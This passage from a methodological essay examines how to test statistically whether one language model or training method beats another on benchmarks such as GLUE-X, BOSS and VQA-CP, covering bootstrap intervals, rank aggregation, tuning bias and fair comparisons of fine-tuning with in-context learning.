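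GLUE-X has far more test items. Even if exactly one of the two models is right on 20% of them, the standard error of the difference in their scores is about 0.09 points. ELECTRA-large's lead of 1.81 points is about 20 times that, so the sampling of test items cannot explain it, and could not explain even a half-point lead.

The bootstrap is a more flexible way to estimate this uncertainty. Longjohn and colleagues used it on the image benchmark. They drew a new test set for each task by sampling its items with replacement, recomputed the averages, and repeated this many times. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval. Sup-Rotation's estimated lead over Sup-Exemplar was 0.3 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.8. Both models were clearly ahead of the third, by 1.6 and 1.3 points respectively.

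Longjohn and colleagues did not have the models' answers to individual items, so they simulated answers that matched the published accuracies. The simulation could not reproduce how often two models actually got the same items right. They calculate that if two models' averages have a correlation of 0.5 and similar variances, the standard deviation of the difference is about 70% of what it would be with no correlation. The interval around 0.3 might therefore have been narrower with the real answers.

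The bootstrap also keeps the trained models fixed. Longjohn and colleagues defend this for people who are choosing among finished models, but it does not support a claim about a training method, because training with another seed would produce a different model. The GLUE-X tables give one score for each model and task, with no measure of the spread between runs, so the figure of 20 standard errors applies only to the models that Yang and colleagues trained.

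### If the tasks are a sample

If a paper concludes that one model "generalises better", most readers will expect it to do better on tasks outside the benchmark too. On this view, the benchmark's tasks are a sample of possible tasks, and each task provides one observation. *Time for a change* (2016), a tutorial on comparing classifiers, describes the usual procedure, which is to average the difference between two classifiers on each dataset, then test whether those averages are consistently above or below zero.

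GLUE-X has more than six million test items, but this procedure reduces them to the eight differences in the table above. More items would make each difference more precise but wouldn't show whether ELECTRA-large or T5-large would score higher on a ninth task. If differences between the two models vary as much on other tasks as they do here, detecting a true average lead of 1.81 points with 80% power would take about 55 tasks, and detecting a true lead of half a point would take about 720. Fewer tasks would be enough for two models whose difference in score varied less from task to task.

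One objection to the t-test is that GLUE's tasks are not a random sample from any defined population of tasks. They also overlap. MNLI, QNLI and RTE are all inference tasks, and in GLUE-X the MRPC and QQP models share a test set of Twitter paraphrases. Eight related tasks may provide less information than eight independent ones, which would make the t-test's interval too narrow.

The t-test's large p-value also does not show that the two models are equally good. The interval from −2.2 to 5.8 includes zero, but it also includes an average lead of more than five points.

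So the evidence that ELECTRA-large scored higher on this benchmark is overwhelming, but the evidence that it would score higher on other tasks is weak. A paper needs the first calculation to support a claim about these tasks. To support a claim about tasks in general, it needs the second calculation and a reason to think that its tasks are typical.

A Bayesian hierarchical model treats a language model's accuracies on different tasks as draws from a common distribution, which pulls noisy estimates from small tasks towards the overall pattern. Longjohn and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation in which model B is truly 2.5 points better than model A on a 200-item task and equal to it on two much larger tasks. The bootstrap interval for the difference in averages included zero, while the Bayesian interval did not.

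This example overstates the advantage of the Bayesian method. The researchers used prior beliefs centred on an accuracy of 50% for model A and 52.5% for model B, each with the weight of about 4,000 items. On the task with 200 items, these priors, which already favoured B, therefore counted about 20 times as much as the data. On the image benchmark, where the researchers used much weaker priors, both methods led to the same conclusions.

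### Replacing the mean with ranks

Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022) reject the mean altogether in *What are the best systems?*. They argue that an average over metrics on different scales can be meaningless, and that rescaling doesn't account for how hard each task is. They propose ranking the systems on each task and combining the rankings. Ideally, they would use the Kemeny consensus, the overall order that disagrees with the task rankings on as few pairs of systems as possible. This is very slow to compute for many systems, so they approximate it with the Borda count, which adds up each system's ranks over all tasks and puts the lowest total first.

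Ranks avoid the problem with CoLA's scale, because doubling every Matthews correlation would change the mean but not the ranks. Colombo and colleagues also found that when they removed some of GLUE's tasks at random, the rank-based order changed less than the mean-based order.

The two methods ranked 105 systems on the GLUE leaderboard similarly, with the same top three. The Kendall correlation between the full orders was 0.92, so about 4% of pairs were in the opposite order. Those changes matter to anyone interested in small differences. For example, one system was eighth by ranks and eleventh by the mean.

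Stability alone doesn't make a method good, though, since a method can be stable because it ignores relevant information. Rankings ignore the size of a lead, so 0.01 points counts as much as 11.55. Among the six best models on the image benchmark, Rotation came last by average accuracy, 4.7 points behind the fifth, but third by average rank. Longjohn and colleagues explain that average ranks reward slight leads on several tasks and penalise large deficits only lightly.

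The ranking of two models can also depend on which other models are included, even though their own scores stay the same. When only ELECTRA-large and T5-large are compared on GLUE-X, their rank totals are 11 and 13, so ELECTRA-large ranks higher. Adding two weaker models, BART-large and T5-small, ties them at 14. Both added models beat ELECTRA-large on MRPC. BART-large also beats it on QNLI, by 80.45 to 80.44, and beats T5-large on QQP. With all 19 models, the totals are 17 and 19, and ELECTRA-large is ahead again.

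The result of a common significance test that compares the average ranks of two systems can also depend on which other systems are included. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) gives a constructed example in which A beats B by 30 points on ten datasets and loses by 30 on ten others. A direct comparison gives p = 1, but when three more algorithms are added to the pool, the difference between A and B is significant under the rank test. In real data from 54 datasets, the difference between one pair of classifiers was significant in seven of the ten possible pools of four.

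This could easily happen by accident. Suppose researchers compare their new method with an existing one and include several weaker versions of the new method. On tasks where the new method wins, its weaker versions may also beat the existing method and push it far down the ranking, whereas the new method drops only to second place on tasks where the existing method wins. Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend the sign test or the Wilcoxon test, which use only the results of the two methods being compared.

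Comparing each pair of models separately may not produce a consistent ranking. Colombo and colleagues give an example with six tasks in which B beats A and C beats B, but A and C tie. A leaderboard needs a rule for such cases, and different rules can produce different winners. When *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) applied a range of voting rules to published results, two of the rules gave a different winner from the average score on GLUE, and seven did on SuperGLUE.

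### Effect sizes and worst-task scores

Medical researchers often combine trials of different sizes by meta-analysis. Sertkan, Althammer and Hofstätter (2023), in *Ranger*, apply this to benchmarks. For each task, they divide the mean difference between two models by the standard deviation of the item scores, which puts different metrics on a common scale. They then take a weighted average of these effect sizes, with weights

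wⱼ = 1 / (Vⱼ + T²),

where Vⱼ is the sampling variance on task j and T² is an estimate of how much the true effect varies between tasks. If T² is zero, tasks with many items dominate. If T² is much larger than the sampling variances, all tasks count about equally, and the uncertainty is close to that of a t-test over tasks.

Sertkan and colleagues used the method to compare BERT with its compressed version, DistilBERT. RTE and WNLI showed the largest effects, in opposite directions, but both have small development sets and together received only 2.4% of the weight. The combined effect was a small but significant loss for DistilBERT. Sertkan and colleagues call this a 2% loss, although their scale is in standard deviations. If they mean 0.02 standard deviations, the loss would be about 0.7 percentage points for a model with 85% accuracy.

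Weighting by precision keeps a few noisy scores from determining the result, but it can also give a task more weight for reasons unrelated to its importance. QQP has 146 times as many development examples as RTE because of how people collected the two datasets, not because detecting duplicate questions is 146 times as important as inference.

The method also needs a score for every item, which correlation metrics do not provide, so Sertkan and colleagues left out CoLA and STS-B. The same choice would erase ELECTRA-large's lead on GLUE-X. Over the remaining six tasks, T5-large is ahead by 0.06 points. (Scoring CoLA by accuracy would be one way to keep it.)

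A reader who worries more about a serious failure than a mediocre average can compare two models by finding the task where each trails the other most. On GLUE-X, ELECTRA-large trails T5-large by at most 2.78 points, on RTE, while T5-large trails ELECTRA-large by as much as 11.55, on CoLA. This is more informative than comparing each model's score on its worst task, which also favours ELECTRA-large by 11.55 points. CoLA is the worst task for all 19 models, so that comparison ignores the other seven tasks. CoLA scores may also be lowest partly because Matthews correlation gives lower numbers than accuracy.

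### Many comparisons and unequal tuning

The 19 models in GLUE-X form 171 pairs. If the models were all equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would give about nine false positives. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. A sign test over eight tasks can never give a p-value below 0.0078, so no difference can be significant after this correction if there are more than six comparisons, and comparing five models with one another takes ten.

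The correction can change a conclusion. After rescaling, the separate confidence intervals for Sup-Rotation and Sup-Exemplar did not overlap, which suggested that Sup-Exemplar was better. But when Longjohn and colleagues estimated the difference directly and corrected for three comparisons, the interval for the difference ran from 0.0 to 2.1 points, and they concluded that neither model was clearly better.

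Choosing how to combine the tasks after seeing the scores is a less visible form of multiple comparisons. Depending on how the scores are combined, ELECTRA-large leads T5-large by 11.55 points or 1.81, ties with it, or trails by 0.06. A researcher who favours either model could find a defensible method that puts it ahead.

A small average difference can also be evidence that a method does no harm. When Drechsel and Herbold compared ways of reducing gender bias, 12 of the 15 variants with GLUE results changed the average by less than one point. The largest gain, 0.94 points, came from a variant they had deliberately biased towards men. There is no obvious reason why that bias would improve language understanding, and one would expect some of the 15 variants to gain by chance. A claim of no harm needs a confidence interval that excludes any loss large enough to matter. Drechsel and Herbold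 report bootstrap intervals in their detailed results.

Tuning a new method more than its baseline can produce a half-point gain on its own, just as picking the best of several runs can. If 20 settings of the new method are equally good, but their average scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best will on average score about 0.56 points above their mean. An equally good baseline tried with only one setting will seem about half a point worse.

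Real improvements can also come from better settings rather than from the new method. Mosbach and colleagues improved the settings for BERT-large, and their gains on RTE, MRPC and CoLA would together add 4.9 points to an eight-task average. Researchers who compare a new method with a baseline that uses the old settings could credit the method with an improvement that the baseline would also have achieved with better settings. Yang and colleagues reduced this risk in GLUE-X by running a grid search, a systematic trial of different settings, for every model.

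### What to report with a half-point gain

A paper that reports an average gain of half a point should give the score, metric and number of test items for every task, so that readers can see whether the gain depends on one task or one small test set. It should also release both models' predictions. Other researchers need them to run a paired bootstrap or McNemar's test, which uses counts of the items that only one model gets right.

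The paper also needs several training runs of each method. With Mosbach and colleagues' improved settings, the variation between seeds on RTE, MRPC and CoLA alone gives an eight-task average a standard deviation of 0.42 points. Detecting a half-point difference with 80% power would then take about 11 runs of each method, even if the other five tasks did not vary.

Readers also need to know how many methods and settings the researchers tried, whether they tuned the baseline as much as the other methods, and whether they chose the tasks and the way of combining scores before seeing the results. The researchers should also state whether their claim is about these tasks or about tasks in general, and give the uncertainty interval for that claim.

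Suppose a new method gains 1.2, 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 points on seven tasks and loses 0.3 on the eighth. Its average gain is 0.5, and the t-test over tasks gives a 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.9. If each difference is an average over enough runs, and both methods had the same tuning, this is good evidence of a small gain on these tasks and some evidence of a gain on similar ones. A method that gained four points on RTE and nothing elsewhere would have the same average, but its interval over tasks would run from −0.7 to 1.7, so it would be better to report the result as a gain on RTE.

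## Can these tests show that one training method generalises better than another?

They can, if the training method is the only thing that differs. Many comparisons also change the model size, the amount of training data or how researchers pick the final checkpoint, and any of these can affect an out-of-distribution score more than the method does.

### Training the whole model or only the head

The head is the last layer of a classifier and turns the model's internal features into a label. Researchers can update every weight during fine-tuning, or they can freeze the pretrained features and train only the head, which is called linear probing.

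Full fine-tuning usually gives the higher ID score. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, argue that it can also give the lower OOD score. Their proof uses a simple model,

f(x) = vᵀBx,

where the matrix B computes features from the input x, and v is the head. Training changes B only in the directions covered by the training inputs. The head adapts to these altered features, and then no longer suits the features of unfamiliar inputs, which have not changed.

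Here is a small invented example. Inputs have two parts, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is x₁ + x₂. Pretraining has already produced the ideal feature, x₁ + x₂, so the ideal head is v = 1. In the training data x₂ is always 0, and the head starts at 0. Linear probing raises v to 1 and gets every input right. Full fine-tuning raises v and the feature's weight on x₁ together, and stops when their product reaches 1. With very small training steps, this happens at v = 0.79 and a weight of 1.27, so the model has learned

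f(x) = 0.79 × (1.27x₁ + x₂) = x₁ + 0.79x₂.

The fine-tuned model fits the training data perfectly but is wrong whenever x₂ is not 0. Stopping earlier would not help, because v is even further from 1 at every earlier step. But if the head had started at 1, fine-tuning would have changed nothing. Kumar and colleagues therefore propose training the head first and then fine-tuning the whole model.

They tested all three methods on ten image distribution shifts. The last two columns of the table give OOD accuracy on a large shift (from sketches to photographs, clip art and paintings) and on a very small one.

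| Method | ID average | OOD average | Sketches → other images | CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 | 55.5 | 92.3 |
| Head only | 82.9 | 66.2 | 79.7 | 82.7 |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7 | 68.9 | 80.7 | 93.5 |

Kumar and colleagues compared the methods carefully. They started each method from the same pretrained models and chose its settings using in-distribution validation data. They tried the same number of learning rates for both methods that fine-tune the whole model, and on most datasets they ran each setting three times.

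Training only the head beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts and lost on the two whose test sets most closely resemble the training data, as the theory predicts. The size of the advantage is less certain, because three shifts account for most of the 6.9-point lead in the OOD average. Over the other seven, the lead is only 1.2 points. The theory is also idealised. In the proof, fine-tuning doesn't move features in unfamiliar directions at all, but on one dataset it moved the features of OOD images 89% as far as those of ID images.

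Yang and colleagues tried the same three methods on MNLI with RoBERTa-base and got a different result. Training only the head gave low accuracy both in and out of distribution, while training the head first was slightly better than ordinary fine-tuning. They suggest that freezing the features hurts accuracy more in language tasks, which they consider more complex.

This is consistent with the theory, which applies when the pretrained features are already good enough for the task and the shift is large. Low ID accuracy suggests that RoBERTa's frozen features were not good enough for NLI, and one of the three OOD sets was MNLI's mismatched section, which differs very little from the training distribution. But the result shows that linear probing's advantage on images does not carry over to every GLUE task. The evidence for training the head first is weaker, since it consists of a slight gain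 for one model on one task.

### Updating only a few weights

LoRA falls between these extremes. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix W and learns a change to it as the product of two thin matrices,

W + ΔW, with ΔW = UV.

If W is 768 × 768 and the inner dimension of the product is 8, LoRA trains 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. Such a small change might preserve more of what the model learned in pretraining, and so help it generalise better.

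Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned OPT models on 16 RTE examples and tested them on HANS. LoRA and full fine-tuning gave very similar results in and out of distribution when both used a text pattern in place of a new head. Awadalla and colleagues likewise found that LoRA models followed the same trend as fully fine-tuned ones on question answering. In the Mosbach test, pattern-based fine-tuning did better overall than fine-tuning with a new random head. This fits the argument about distorted features, because a pattern lets the model keep its pretrained output layer. But the pattern also gives the model a hint about the task, so the comparison isn't a clean test of that argument.

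LoRA can still pick up unwanted patterns. In more recent work, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues used it to train a model on politically right-leaning financial advice from Reddit, and the model's answers on unrelated political topics moved to the right too. Their method of removing one direction from the gradients more than halved this drift, and the financial advice improved. LoRA might still be less prone to this problem than full fine-tuning.

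### Fine-tuning or in-context learning

As Mosbach and colleagues pointed out, most of the early studies that favoured in-context learning over fine-tuning used much larger models for in-context learning. One study also fine-tuned its model on a full training set but gave the prompted model only a few examples.

To make the comparison fairer, they used seven OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, and gave both methods 16 examples. They repeated each experiment with ten different sets of examples and chose the fine-tuning checkpoint by its in-distribution score. The table shows how many percentage points fine-tuning was ahead on HANS's lexical overlap examples when both methods used the same model.

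| Model size | Examples from RTE | Examples from MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0 | 0 |
| 1.3 billion | +2 | +1 |
| 2.7 billion | +3 | +1 |
| 6.7 billion | +12 | +9 |
| 13 billion | +11 | +8 |
| 30 billion | −2 | 0 |

If we instead compare the prompted 30-billion-parameter model with the fine-tuned 350-million-parameter one, as the earlier studies in effect did, prompting leads by 9 points with RTE and 7 with MNLI. This lead disappears when the models are the same size. Results were similar with Pythia, another family of models, where fine-tuning matched or beat prompting at all five sizes.

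The table is weaker evidence that fine-tuning is better. The small models scored close to chance with either method, so their ties are little evidence either way, and fine-tuning had no lead at 30 billion parameters. Mosbach and colleagues nevertheless conclude that fine-tuning outperforms in-context learning for OPT-30B. Their conclusion seems to rest on their other analysis, in which they chose checkpoints by their score on the OOD test set. This favours fine-tuning, because a prompted model has no checkpoints to choose from.

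Giving both methods 16 examples also removes a practical advantage of fine-tuning. OPT's prompts could not hold even 32 examples from RTE, but fine-tuning can use any number, and the larger models' OOD scores rose with more examples. An experiment with equal data tests which method learns more from the same examples, but someone with thousands of labelled examples might care more about which method does best using all of them.

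### Why BOSS and GLUE-X seem to disagree

Yuan and colleagues recommend fine-tuning for data like the training set and prompting large models for OOD data. Their own results show how much this advice depends on the model. The table compares four prompted models with T5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on each task's full training set. Every prompt included examples from the ID dataset.

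| Prompted model | ID sets where it beat fine-tuned T5-3B | OOD sets where it did |
|---|---|---|
| T5-3B itself | 0 of 5 | 2 of 15 |
| LLaMA-7B | 1 of 5 | 3 of 15 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 0 of 5 | 10 of 15 |
| text-davinci-003 | 1 of 5 | 11 of 15 |

If prompting itself caused the better generalisation, LLaMA-7B should have benefited too. The two OpenAI models probably did better because they were better models, or because their training included similar data. Prompting T5-3B is not a fair test either, because T5-3B barely learns from prompts. Adding examples did not change its scores on sentiment, toxicity or NLI.

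BOSS's test sets also put fine-tuning at a disadvantage, because BOSS favoured those that were hard for a fine-tuned model. A prompted model may have different weaknesses, so we expect it to look relatively good on them. Something similar happened on Adversarial NLI, where models looked relatively good if they were unlike the one annotators had tried to fool.

GLUE-X did not select its test sets by difficulty, and the prompted models did worse on them than the fine-tuned ELECTRA-large. With one example per label, text-davinci-003 averaged 65.0 out of distribution and gpt-3.5-turbo 66.9, compared with 74.6 for ELECTRA-large. As a percentage of in-distribution performance, the drops were similar, at about 15% for the prompted models and 16% for ELECTRA-large. Yang and colleagues list drops of about 11.5 and 21.87, which make prompting look much more robust, but the first figure is in percentage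 points and the second is a percentage based on a misprinted average.

Calderon and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models did better in their training domain, while prompted models often did better across domains, but they too compared different models, such as RoBERTa-large and GPT-3.5. A prompted model may also show a small drop simply because it makes little use of its examples. In BOSS, text-davinci-003 scored 50.9% on Adversarial NLI with examples from MNLI and 49.9% with examples from Adversarial NLI.

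Fine-tuning a small model can also beat prompting a much larger one. In *Small LLMs for Medical NLP*, Ferrazzi, Franzin and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train small models on Italian medical tasks. The best, based on Qwen3-1.7B, averaged 9.2 points more than Qwen3-32B with four examples in its prompt. The average covers tasks that the small model had trained on, so this in-distribution lead is not evidence of better generalisation.

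### Learning new facts

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) found a clear advantage for in-context learning on a different kind of task. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash invented facts, either through fine-tuning or in the prompt, then tested whether it could draw simple conclusions from them. For example, given "femp are more dangerous than glon", the model should conclude that glon are less dangerous than femp. The nonsense words made it very unlikely that pretraining had covered these facts.

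On facts about fictional celebrities, the prompted model was nearly perfect when a question reversed the order of name and description. The fine-tuned model scored close to zero because it always chose names that had been answers during training. The prompted model also did much better on syllogisms. It did only moderately better on a larger set of connected facts about 110 categories, where both models did poorly on categories with only one fact in the training data.

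The comparison was nearly equal. Both methods used the same model, and the facts were the same except on the largest datasets, where the prompt held only an eighth of the documents. If anything, this put in-context learning at a disadvantage. On the connected facts, Lampinen and colleagues also gave ordinary fine-tuning the document format that suited it best.

The result doesn't conflict with the one for OPT, because the tasks test different abilities. An NLI item contains everything the model has to compare, and the training examples only teach it what to do. In the invented-facts tests, the model has to use information that appears only in the training documents. A fine-tuned model has to retrieve that information from its weights.

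Lampinen and colleagues greatly improved the results of fine-tuning by prompting a model to write rephrasings of the training documents and conclusions that follow from them, then adding these to the training set. Fine-tuning on the larger set often matched or beat in-context learning. It also used more computation, so the improvement should be attributed to the whole procedure, including the extra data.

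### A method for removing shortcuts

Debiasing methods change training so that a model gains less from a shortcut. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, describe a simple one for visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about images. Such models often guess from the first few words of the question, much as NLI models guess from the hypothesis. The method works as follows:

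1. Compute the usual loss on a batch of real questions and images.
2. Copy each question and pair it with an image from another example.
3. Find the probability that the model gives to the original answer for this mismatched pair. If it is high, the model is probably answering from the question alone.
4. Add this probability to the loss, multiplied by a weight λ, and update the model to reduce the total.

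For questions q, images v, random images ṽ and correct answers a, the total is

Σ loss(q, v, a) + λ Σ P(a | q, ṽ).

An earlier method for NLI similarly pairs hypotheses with random premises.

This penalty can reverse a shortcut instead of removing it. Suppose that 80% of training questions beginning "Is there a" have the answer "yes" and the rest have "no". If the model answers "yes" to mismatched pairs with probability p, the average penalty is

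0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p,

which is lowest when p is 0. The penalty therefore pushes the model towards always answering "no", not towards an even split.

### When researchers tune a method to the test

Reversing the shortcut works very well on VQA-CP, the benchmark researchers commonly used for these methods. VQA-CP is an existing dataset rearranged so that, for each type of question, answers that are common in training are rare in the test set, and vice versa.

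Teney, Kafle and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a baseline that ignores the image. It recognises the type of question from the question's first words and picks an answer at random, favouring answers that were rare in training. The table gives accuracies for this baseline, an ordinary model, and the same ordinary model with two strengths of the penalty.

| Method | ID, all questions | OOD, all questions | OOD, yes/no | OOD, open-ended |
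|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 64.7 | 38.8 | 43.0 | 44.0 |
| Penalty, λ = 5 | 59.3 | 51.2 | 75.1 | 46.0 |
| Penalty, λ = 12 | 54.2 | 55.4 | 83.9 | 44.2 |
| Reversed random guesses | 24.4 | 31.8 | 83.3 | 0.0 |

On yes/no questions, the random baseline beat every published method in the comparison, the best of which had scored 72.8%. With λ = 12, the penalty raised the overall OOD score by 16.6 points but hardly changed accuracy on open-ended questions, which are much harder to game. The smaller penalty raised accuracy on open-ended questions by two points, which may be a real improvement, though it modestly lowered in-distribution performance.

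Two common practices hid the problem. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so most researchers used the OOD test set to choose their settings. They also measured ID performance after retraining the model on the original dataset, where opposite answers are about equally common. With λ = 12, the retrained model's ID score was 2.7 points lower than with ordinary training, while the model tested out of distribution had an ID score 10.5 points lower.

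An OOD test is supposed to stand in for data that nobody has seen. If researchers design or tune a method knowing how the test set differs from the training set, a higher score may only mean that they have adapted the method to that difference. The method can still help someone who expects the same shift, but the score is no longer good evidence that it will help with other shifts.

GLUE-style tests have the same weakness. Suppose a training method makes a model answer "not entailment" whenever two sentences share most of their words. The model would score 100% on the HANS examples where the overlap shortcut fails and 0% on those where it works. If a paper reported only the first score, the method would seem to have solved the problem.

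### Five methods against ordinary fine-tuning

Yuan and colleagues used BOSS to test five methods meant to improve robustness. Two of them, word edits and the ensemble, do not apply to question answering or named entity recognition, so each has only nine OOD scores. The last two columns of the table compare each method with ordinary fine-tuning.

| Method | What it changes in training | OOD sets where it did better | Mean change in OOD score |
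|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | Adds small, deliberately harmful changes to the word vectors | 9 of 15 | +0.9 |
| Label smoothing | Aims for slightly less than 100% confidence | 7 of 15 | −0.2 |
| Focal loss | Gives more weight to examples the model finds hard | 8 of 15 | −0.4 |
| EDA | Adds copies of examples with words replaced, moved or deleted | 2 of 9 | −1.3 |
| Ensemble | Combines the model with one that relies on shortcuts, so that it learns what the other misses | 1 of 9 | −10.5 |

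Yuan and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning remains a strong baseline. FreeLB is the only method with a positive average gain, at 0.9 points, and its largest gain, 6.1 points on AdvCivil, accounts for nearly half of the total. The paper reports a single score per dataset with no measure of variation between runs, so the average gain could easily be noise.

The results may also contain errors. The ensemble scores 17.79 on two different NLI datasets, and EDA's four toxicity scores are identical to those of ordinary fine-tuning. Without the two suspicious NLI scores, the ensemble's average loss is 4.3 points instead of 10.5.

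The methods may also not all have used the same model. Yuan and colleagues say they used T5-base for every task except finding names, but their sentiment scores for ordinary fine-tuning match, to two decimal places, the scores they report elsewhere for T5-large, a bigger model. If ordinary fine-tuning used T5-large and the other methods used T5-base, the comparison favours ordinary fine-tuning. So although the results give little reason to adopt any of the five methods, they are not strong evidence that the methods don't work.

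### A fair comparison

To test whether a new debiasing method generalises better than ordinary fine-tuning on MNLI, researchers should start both methods from the same pretrained checkpoint and use the same training examples. If the new method needs extra data or a second model, they should give ordinary fine-tuning the same resources where possible, or report the difference. On ImageNet, Kumar and colleagues tested a two-stage method that trains the head first. They halved the length of each stage so that the method used no more computation than ordinary fine-tuning.

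Both methods also need the same tuning budget, which for ordinary fine-tuning should cover different learning rates and training lengths. The researchers should choose the settings and the checkpoint using ID validation data. If the other method needs OOD data for tuning, that data should come from a different source than the final test and should also be available for ordinary fine-tuning.

The researchers should fix the method before they look at any final test score, then run the same trained models on the ID and OOD sets. Teney, Kafle and colleagues recommend tests that cover several kinds and degrees of shift. For MNLI, these could include NLI data from another source, a challenge set for the shortcut that the method targets, and one for a shortcut that it doesn't. A gain on the targeted challenge set alone would support only a claim about that shortcut. Results on a test set that did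 not exist when the researchers designed the method would be especially good evidence, because they could not have adapted the method to it.

Papers that compare training methods should report each test set separately, and split challenge sets into examples where the shortcut helps and examples where it hurts. A baseline that reverses the shortcut would show how much of the gain is possible without understanding the text. If the method has a weight like λ, the papers should show how the in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores change as it increases.

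Researchers need to run each method with enough seeds to detect the size of difference they are looking for, which for BERT on HANS could mean dozens of runs. Comparing many methods this way takes a lot of compute, so it may be better to compare two methods thoroughly than ten methods with one run each.

If the claim is about the method in general, researchers also need to repeat the comparison with several pretrained models. With 16 examples from RTE, fine-tuning beat in-context learning by 11 points for the 13-billion-parameter OPT model but trailed it by two points for the 30-billion-parameter one. A study of either model alone, however carefully controlled, would have been misleading about the other.
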